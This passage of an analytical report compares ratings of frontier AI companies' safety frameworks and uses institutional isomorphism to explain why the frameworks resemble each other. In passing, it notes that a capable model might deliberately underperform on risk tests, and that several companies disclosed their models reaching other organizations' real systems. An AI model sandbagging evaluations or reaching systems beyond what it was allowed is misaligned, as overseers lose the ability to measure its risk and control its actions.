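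A fuller check is to consider every possible way of dividing the weight among the four dimensions, treating each as equally likely. If *g*, *t*, *a* and *i* are the weights for governance, treatment, analysis and identification, Meta leads Google DeepMind whenever 3*g* − 7*t* + 6*a* + *i* is above zero, where the coefficients are the differences between the two companies' scores. This holds for 67 percent of the divisions. Anthropic leads OpenAI in 57 percent, and Microsoft leads xAI in 61 percent. The closer a figure is to 50 percent, the more the order depends on the weights; at 100 percent, the same company would lead whatever the weights.

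Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places under all nine sets of weights, at least six points ahead of third place, and Magic, Naver and Cohere take the last three. OpenAI scores higher than every company except Anthropic and G42 on all four dimensions, so no weighting could put it behind the other nine. Cohere could not rank above ninth under any weighting, because eight companies score at least as high on every dimension.

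These calculations don't change the weights inside each dimension, which also matter. The scorers gave Meta 25 percent for covering the main risks in the research literature, a criterion worth 5 percent of the total. The next score down on their scale is 10 percent, which would have lowered Meta's total by 0.75 of a point, exactly its lead over Google DeepMind.

### Why the ratings disagree

Two ratings can also differ because the raters used different criteria, considered different documents, scored different versions of a framework, or interpreted the same wording differently.

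Microsoft's standing relative to Anthropic depends on the criteria. Its framework has all nine elements METR checks for, as does Anthropic's, but its SaferAI score is about half of Anthropic's. Both comparisons used only the companies' frameworks, and both used version 2.2 of Anthropic's, so differences in source documents or dates don't explain the gap. About 30 percent of the 16-point difference comes from risk identification, which none of METR's nine elements covers. The rest comes from dimensions that METR's elements cover at least in part, but where SaferAI requires more and grades how well each framework meets its criteria.

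Still, the two comparisons put the companies in a similar order. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements are also the top six in SaferAI's ranking, and Amazon, with eight, comes seventh. Only Magic is clearly out of order, since it has more elements than xAI and Nvidia but a lower score. The comparisons differ mostly because companies with the same number of elements in METR's count get different scores from SaferAI.

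Google DeepMind ranked above Meta before either company had a framework. In a review of company policies from October 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75 percent and Meta 48 percent. It credited Google DeepMind for internal practices, such as requiring teams to consult a dedicated data team before using data for research. SaferAI's first ratings also put Google DeepMind in a higher category than Meta, according to the news report *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*.

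| Rating | What it draws on | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre, 2023 | Company policies | 75% | 48% |
| SaferAI, 2024 | Frameworks, system cards and research | "Weak" | "Very weak" |
| AI Lab Watch, 2025 | Work to avert catastrophic risks | 20% | 5% |
| SaferAI, 2025 texts | Frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Mainly frameworks, including newer texts | C | C- |

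Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind only in the rating limited to the 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind may well do more than it promises, but the ratings don't establish this, because SaferAI also changed its criteria when it narrowed the set of documents, and Meta published its first framework between the two ratings. The table can't show how much of Meta's gain came from each change.

The effect of a framework's revision on its score is easier to isolate when one team rescores one company. After xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises in August 2025, Stelling and colleagues lowered its scores for escalation and for sharing information with outsiders, among others. The cause of a change is harder to identify between whole editions of an index. In the Future of Life Institute's overall ranking, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between winter 2025 and summer 2026, and xAI fell from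 fourth to seventh. In the same period, the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer, and xAI, for the first time, did not return the institute's survey. The missing answers could explain some of xAI's fall.

### How well scorers agree

Comparing the two editions of SaferAI's study gives a rough test of the scorers' consistency. The twelve companies are in the same order in the earlier edition, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), as in the later one, and no company's total differs by more than a point.

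Individual scores changed more than the totals. For internal audit, Microsoft went from 75 percent to 50, G42 from 50 to 25, and Google DeepMind from 25 to 10. Changed weights can't explain this, because these are scores on a single criterion. The scorers seem to have become stricter about the same kind of evidence, such as Microsoft's one mention of "independent internal audit". For analysis and evaluation as a whole, Meta fell from 30 to 27 while Google DeepMind rose from 18 to 21, which halved Meta's lead. The small changes in the totals are reassuring, but they show only that one team's totals were consistent. Another team might read the frameworks more generously throughout, or be stricter with some companies than with others.

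The researchers reported "minimal substantial disagreement" among themselves in the earlier edition but gave no figure. Outsiders can't calculate how closely the Future of Life Institute's reviewers agreed either, because their individual grades are confidential.

The best available figure for agreement between scorers comes from Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledge, in which two scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of yes-or-no answers. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each scorer answered "yes" half the time, guessing alone would produce 50 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, would then be (0.756 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answered "yes" 70 percent of the time, kappa would be about 0.42. SaferAI's scorers chose among seven levels instead of two,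 so they would probably agree exactly less often, though a disagreement between 10 and 25 percent matters less than one between yes and no.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rate the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They order nine of the ten pairs the same way, differing only on Google DeepMind and Meta. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be. The two ratings share evidence, and according to Stelling and colleagues, the institute's July 2025 index imported SaferAI's ratings outright.

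The two groups defend opposite approaches to expert judgment. Stelling and colleagues criticize expert panels for relying on undocumented judgment calls, which leave a company unsure how to improve. The institute lets its experts decide what matters most and accepts that this can make their judgments less consistent with one another. A checklist makes disagreements easier to trace, but scorers still have to use judgment, for example when deciding whether a paragraph deserves 25 or 50 percent.

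### Does a long text earn credit for its length?

SaferAI's rankings depend to some extent on its scale, which gives partial credit for practices a framework doesn't adequately describe. A framework that barely acknowledged all 65 practices would score 10 percent, level with Naver and ahead of Cohere. One that gave a few details on every practice, but an adequate account of none, would score 25 percent, more than ten of the twelve companies.

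Stelling and colleagues limit this effect by rating only the frameworks, and they see little reason for a company to keep its risk-management plans private unless the plans are sensitive. Detail is useful in itself because it lets outsiders check a company's promises, for example when the company promises to test every six months rather than "regularly". I think this justifies rewarding detail on the practices that matter most. It is a weaker reason to reward breadth, since a small company may do better to handle two serious risks well than to mention everything on a list.

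Length can also lower a company's score, because scorers give no credit for passages they miss. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence noted that Anthropic had spread its 2023 answers over several web pages, which made them harder to analyze.

### Are cautious promises penalised unfairly?

SaferAI would give a higher score to a company that writes "we will pause" and doesn't than to one that writes "we may pause" and does, even though the second company has behaved better. The researchers accept that promises aren't enough and that rating them could encourage companies to look safe on paper. They defend firm wording by arguing that discretion does the most damage when the pressure to release a model is strongest, which is when a promise made in advance is supposed to help.

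Meta's promise to "stop development" is a good test of both positions. The earlier edition of SaferAI's study singled it out as explicit, but Meta removed those words from its next framework, so a high score for firm wording evidently didn't predict that the wording would last. But outsiders noticed the removal because the original promise was clear. If Meta had written "may consider stopping", it could have changed its plans without revising the framework.

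Lower marks for the word "may" are fair in a rating of what companies have committed to. They mislead readers who treat the rating as a forecast of what companies will do, and that mistake does the most harm to a company that always follows a modest framework.

### Do criteria from aviation and nuclear power suit AI?

The case for borrowing from these industries is that they have managed catastrophic risks for decades. Some of their practices need little adaptation. For example, an internal auditor can check whether staff followed a procedure in much the same way at an AI company as at a power station.

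Other criteria assume that someone can measure the risk. SaferAI wants companies to set limits, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, and to state the overall risk they accept as severity multiplied by probability. AI developers lack the failure records that airlines can use to estimate risk this way. A capable model might also distort the measurement by deliberately doing badly on a test. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that dangers in aviation and nuclear power stay relatively static while AI keeps changing, and that methods for some of their criteria may not exist yet. They conclude that AI companies need to plan further ahead than those industries did.

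That is a good reason to set limits in advance, but it doesn't make an invented probability informative. A company that published "a one in 100,000 chance per year" without a sound method would satisfy the criterion and could mislead readers.

The strictest borrowed criteria lower companies' scores more than they change their ranking. Under the weights in SaferAI's earlier edition, the criterion for a fully numerical risk tolerance is worth about 2.3 percent of the total score. All twelve companies scored zero on it, so removing it would not change the ranking.

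More fundamentally, a checklist of established practices can miss a better plan. Alaga and colleagues suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. That policy could fit in a paragraph and would score almost nothing for safety drills, audit or monitoring after release, even if it were the safest policy of all.

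### Tests for a sounder ranking

In a better study, two people would first score every framework separately and publish how closely they agreed before discussing anything. Because the scale has seven levels, they should measure agreement with weighted kappa, which treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. They should also report it for each criterion. Alaga and colleagues warn that criteria that are hard to measure objectively can produce inconsistent scores, and separate figures would show which criteria to rewrite or drop.

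Language models could add more scores cheaply, but twenty runs of one model would repeat the same misreadings and shouldn't count as twenty scorers. The model's developer might also be one of the companies under review. Researchers would need to compare the model's scores with human scores before relying on them.

The study should then give each company a range of places, as in the table above, and vary the weights of individual criteria as well as those of the four dimensions. For Microsoft, "between fourth and ninth" is a more accurate result than "sixth".

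Blind scoring would test for favoritism. An assistant could remove company names, replace distinctive terms such as "Critical Capability Level" with neutral ones, and show the scorer every company's passage on one criterion in random order. Some scorers would still recognize a framework they knew well. Blind scoring would be most useful for G42, because SaferAI helped write its framework. G42 is in third place, three points ahead of Meta, so a modest drop in its score would put it behind Meta.

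Researchers could also test the effect of length by padding a short framework to twice its size, without adding any commitments, and checking whether its score rises. To test whether scorers notice a plan that wouldn't work, researchers could write a detailed framework with dangerously high thresholds and mix it in with the real ones.

Testing whether a high score predicts safer conduct would be harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which SaferAI ranks in the top four, have all disclosed that their models reached other organizations' real systems. Their frameworks may have failed, or they may test more and disclose more than lower-ranked companies do. Researchers would need incident reports that don't depend on the developer's openness, such as reports from the organizations whose systems the models entered.

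## Why the frameworks resemble each other

Sociologists call the process by which organizations in the same field grow alike *institutional isomorphism*. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out the idea in 1983 in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (reprinted 2000). They argued that the state and the professions, more than market competition, now push organizations toward the same form, and they described three ways this happens:

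- **Coercive pressure** comes from organizations that a company depends on, such as governments, and from what society expects of it. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* gives the example of WNET, a New York public television station. WNET relied on government money, and after the Reagan administration cut that funding, it was under pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington.
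- **Imitation** happens when an organization doesn't know what works and copies others that seem successful or influential.
- **Professional norms** spread when people with the same training and contacts bring the same idea of good practice to different employers.

Pressure, imitation and professional norms should each leave different evidence in the frameworks. Companies under pressure would publish near deadlines and use the wording of the pledge or law they were responding to. Imitators' frameworks would resemble those of prominent companies. If professional norms matter, companies that share advisers, industry bodies or former staff should have similar frameworks. These mechanisms can operate together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

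### Deadlines and laws

Thirteen signatories of the Seoul commitments had no framework when they signed in May 2024, and Alaga and colleagues note that these companies promised one before the Paris summit of February 2025. Alaga and colleagues counted four companies with frameworks in September 2024. METR listed twelve in March 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, which had published theirs in February. METR's December 2025 list had the same twelve companies.

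This is good evidence that the deadline mattered. Models became much more capable during 2025, so if companies had been responding mainly to growing danger, some of the remaining signatories should have published frameworks later that year. But the pressure from the deadline was weak, since eight of the twenty eventual signatories still had nothing that METR counted as a framework.

Governments may also have influenced when the leading three companies published their frameworks. According to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), the UK government asked developers to outline their scaling policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Anthropic published its policy about six weeks before that summit, OpenAI published about six weeks after it, and Google DeepMind published in the same month as the Seoul summit. METR had already proposed such policies before the UK government's request.

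How to interpret similar wording in the frameworks depends on which text the companies were responding to. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks from Cohere, Nvidia or Naver. The pledge led these companies to publish frameworks but had less effect on their content.

The companies followed the laws more closely. xAI adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic harm on December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect. Microsoft's February 2026 additions followed the final EU code, and OpenAI's May 2026 compliance framework uses some of the code's language. A company has more reason to copy a text's exact wording if a regulator may compare that text with the company's framework.

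However, a framework can also match a law because legislators copied the companies. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared six US state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a law that Anthropic proposed. The same four duties recur throughout: write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. CSIS attributes this consensus to "coevolution" between governments and companies. It thinks the Seoul text probably resulted from negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the summit.

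The American bills that passed were mostly the ones closest to existing industry practice. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but they later removed the requirement. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois is an exception, because its new law requires outside evaluation.

*From Principles to Rules* suggests why governments might defer to companies in this way. Companies have most of the expertise and regulators lack it, so the paper recommends keeping any legal requirement for a scaling policy fairly abstract for now.

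*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes how powerful organizations in other industries try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone, as when car makers influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. The leading AI companies may have done something similar. If so, later adopters that followed the Seoul commitments or SB 53 were partly following Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even if they never read those companies' frameworks.

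### Copying prominent companies

Organizations can copy what most others do, what certain kinds of organization do, or what has worked. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* tested for all three by looking at which investment banks buyers chose to advise them on 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, and found evidence of each. When uncertainty was greater, buyers were more likely to copy common choices and, to some extent, the choices of certain kinds of organization, but no more likely to copy choices that had worked.

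Nobody can yet point to a catastrophe that a framework prevented, so AI developers could hardly copy what had worked. An unsure company would be more likely to copy what was common or what a prestigious competitor had done. Microsoft's near-verbatim overlap with OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the testing rule that Naver announced a month after Google DeepMind's are both consistent with this.

Imitation explains some of the frameworks' sentences well, but it fits other cases less well. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta, a later adopter. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but its term "critical capability" is closer to Google DeepMind's term than to Anthropic's. Imitation also does not explain why Cohere and Nvidia, which could have copied any of the leaders' published texts, wrote two of the least similar frameworks.

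### Shared advisers, industry bodies and staff

If professional norms spread through the Frontier Model Forum, its members' frameworks should be more alike than those of other companies. By METR's December 2025 count, they are. The frameworks of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) include an average of 8.8 of the nine elements and range from eight to nine. Those of the six non-members average 6.0 and range from four to nine.

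The members also share vocabulary. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft use the term "capability thresholds", while Amazon and Google DeepMind use close variants.

Membership may not be the cause, because the members are also unusually large or well funded. Wang and colleagues found that the same six companies had the highest scores for keeping the 2023 White House pledge, which covers many subjects besides frameworks. Companies that take such commitments seriously, or can afford more staff to work on them, may be more likely to join the Forum. Comparing a company's policies before and after it joined would be a better test.

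G42 is the only company outside the Forum whose framework has all nine elements, and it had help from SaferAI. This suggests that a developer can learn the standard structure from an adviser without being a Forum member. METR also offers to support developers that are considering a framework.

Written guidance can also spread norms. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), published in the month of the Paris summit, summarizes what companies, governments and researchers thought an effective framework should contain, organized into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The paper appeared too late to have much influence on the frameworks published that month, but companies could have used it when revising them.

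People also move between the organizations that write frameworks and those that advise on the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, is now at Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also co-wrote it, is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

Staff moves between companies can affect what a company copies. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) describes a study of an elite bank that tended to imitate prestigious firms and firms it had recruited executives from. No comparable study has traced a clause in a safety framework to someone who changed jobs, so the idea that staff carried content between frameworks is plausible but has no direct evidence.

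### Similar risks as a rival explanation

The frameworks might be similar simply because the companies face similar problems. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whichever company built the model, and any sensible developer would want to test for that ability, protect the model's weights and prevent misuse. Nuclear and aviation engineers also assess risks in advance and set limits, so AI companies could have borrowed the general approach from them.

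This functional explanation accounts for the most common topics and some of the differences. Cohere, for example, sells models to businesses, and its framework emphasizes insecure code and discrimination. A company only copying prestigious competitors would have little reason to choose those topics over biological weapons.

It explains the timing much less well. Nvidia, Cohere, Microsoft and xAI build very different models, but all had published frameworks by March 2025. Zhipu, which the Future of Life Institute grades alongside the leading three, had no framework on METR's December 2025 list. G42 had a detailed one, though the institute does not grade it.

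*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks with international risk management standards and finds that the frameworks have distinctive features, such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation. Companies working separately might be expected to start from the standards and adapt them in different ways. But the full memo also finds that the standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI and are updated too slowly, so every company had a practical reason to look elsewhere.

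Shared details are better evidence of contact between companies when the risks don't require them. For example, the sixfold testing trigger that Naver shared with Google DeepMind is stronger evidence of contact than a shared promise to test for biological weapons.

Shared omissions can also be evidence that companies influenced one another's frameworks, but they have several possible causes. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that the frameworks concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. Mengesha suggests shared protocols and standing venues for coordination, as in nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, and attributes their absence to incentives. A company that made such preparations would bear much of the cost, while the benefits would be spread across everyone. Each company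 could therefore have left them out independently.

Another omission, a risk tolerance stated entirely in numbers, may be unavoidable until better methods of measuring these risks exist.

A shared omission most strongly suggests that companies modeled their frameworks on earlier ones when the missing measure is useful, inexpensive and well understood. A management committee on risk, which only G42's framework provides for, comes close to fitting that description. The first three frameworks didn't include one, so a company that used them as a model could easily have missed it. Still, Stelling and colleagues offer other possible reasons for gaps in governance, including that companies have not prioritized adding their existing corporate practices to their frameworks.

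### Similar headings and similar strength

Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe a study which found that British public organizations mostly complied with the pressure on them but converged much less on a common practice. The frameworks show the same pattern. All twelve companies met the basic expectation of publishing a framework, and METR found most of its nine elements in nearly every framework. But SaferAI's scores for the same generation of frameworks ranged from 8 to 34 percent.

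A framework may have all the usual sections and still guarantee little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) separates what OpenAI claims from what it concretely commits to, and concludes that a policy is unreliable if the chief executive can override safety recommendations. The title is literally true, because an override means no safeguard is certain. But OpenAI did delay work on Astra in 2026, so a policy without a guarantee can still affect what a company does.

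Convergence also means becoming more alike over time, which a single comparison can't show. Between March and December 2025, METR added six entries to its table and removed one, raising the total from 84 to 89 out of a possible 108. Four of the six additions probably came from more generous readings of unchanged texts, so there was almost no real convergence in headings that year. No published rating has applied the same criteria for strength to the same companies over several years, so the best available evidence on strength is how individual companies changed their promises.

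### Which companies moved

The table shows some of the main revisions and whether each one brought the leading three and the later adopters closer together.

| Developer | Revision | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Removed named safety councils and example figures (September 2025) | Narrower, because a leader became vaguer |
| Anthropic | Dropped its unilateral commitment to pause (February 2026) | Narrower, because a leader promised less |
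| Microsoft | Added loss of control and manipulation (February 2026) | Narrower, because a later adopter covered more |
| xAI | Promised to proceed only if risks are acceptable (June 2026) | Narrower, because a later adopter promised more |
| Meta | Added loss of control but dropped the words "stop development" (April 2026) | Mixed |
| Google DeepMind | Added lower warning levels and a higher security standard (April 2026) | Wider |
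| Anthropic | Strengthened staff reporting channels and outside review (2026) | Wider |

The leaders have moved toward the later adopters on promises to stop at least as much as the later adopters have moved toward them. Anthropic's retreat is the largest single change, and only xAI clearly became firmer among the later adopters. Most of the movement on the range of risks covered came from Microsoft and Meta. Anthropic has moved further ahead on outside review and protection for staff who report breaches.

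A company's framework can become more like another's without copying it. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pause commitment, and there is no sign that it took Amazon's silence on halting development as a model. Competition is the mechanism that *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) adds to the three DiMaggio and Powell proposed to explain why institutions become alike. Beckert also argues that all four can make institutions less alike under some conditions.

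The new laws may push companies' compliance frameworks toward the same definitions and risks. They may also leave companies freer to differ in their voluntary policies, because the compliance frameworks already meet their legal duties. Anthropic, for example, covers cyberattacks in its compliance framework but sets no threshold for them in its voluntary policy.

### When policy and practice separate

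Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them, whether or not the policies make the work better. A company that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule. When an expected policy conflicts with efficient work, the organization can keep the policy on paper and let staff do something else, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*.

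They described several signs of it: goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and data on results disappear. Some of the frameworks have similar features. For example, xAI makes an "overall judgment" of evidence against risk tiers that it doesn't publish.

But a resemblance between frameworks can't show that any company has decoupled its policy from its practice. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but much more varied practices. Two companies could publish identical promises to test their models for biological weapons risks, and one could run demanding tests while the other ran none. A policy adopted under outside pressure can also still be useful. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear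 power.

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI companies, though mostly to ethics and testing in general:

- *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teamers, found that resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities affect how well red teaming works. It also notes that fear of bad publicity discourages companies from disclosing the results, which makes decoupling easier.
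- *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which concerns product managers, notes that staff often have unclear mandates when a company does not build AI ethics into its incentives, such as performance metrics.
- *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that more regulation leads companies to create visible committees and procedures without a matching increase in control. This is a hypothesis, not a finding.
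- *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that people can game requirements for traceability and transparency by complying only symbolically.

There is less evidence about whether companies follow their frameworks. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented theirs and OpenAI as still in progress, and said the extent of implementation was unclear for Google DeepMind and Meta. It based the entries for Anthropic and xAI on the companies' own survey answers. xAI's answer deserves some skepticism because the company released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025.

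A company's attitude to inspection is another clue to whether its policy is decoupled from its practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson infer from the theory that organizations with decoupled policies will try to avoid scrutiny, or at least control it. Anthropic has given METR unusually close access, which is evidence against its policy existing only for show. But Anthropic also decides what METR must redact, so it has some of the control that the theory predicts.

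Policies adopted under pressure can also change practice later. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research on American employment-equity laws. It found that organizations changed their formal structures first and their practices afterward, even though the organizations had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.
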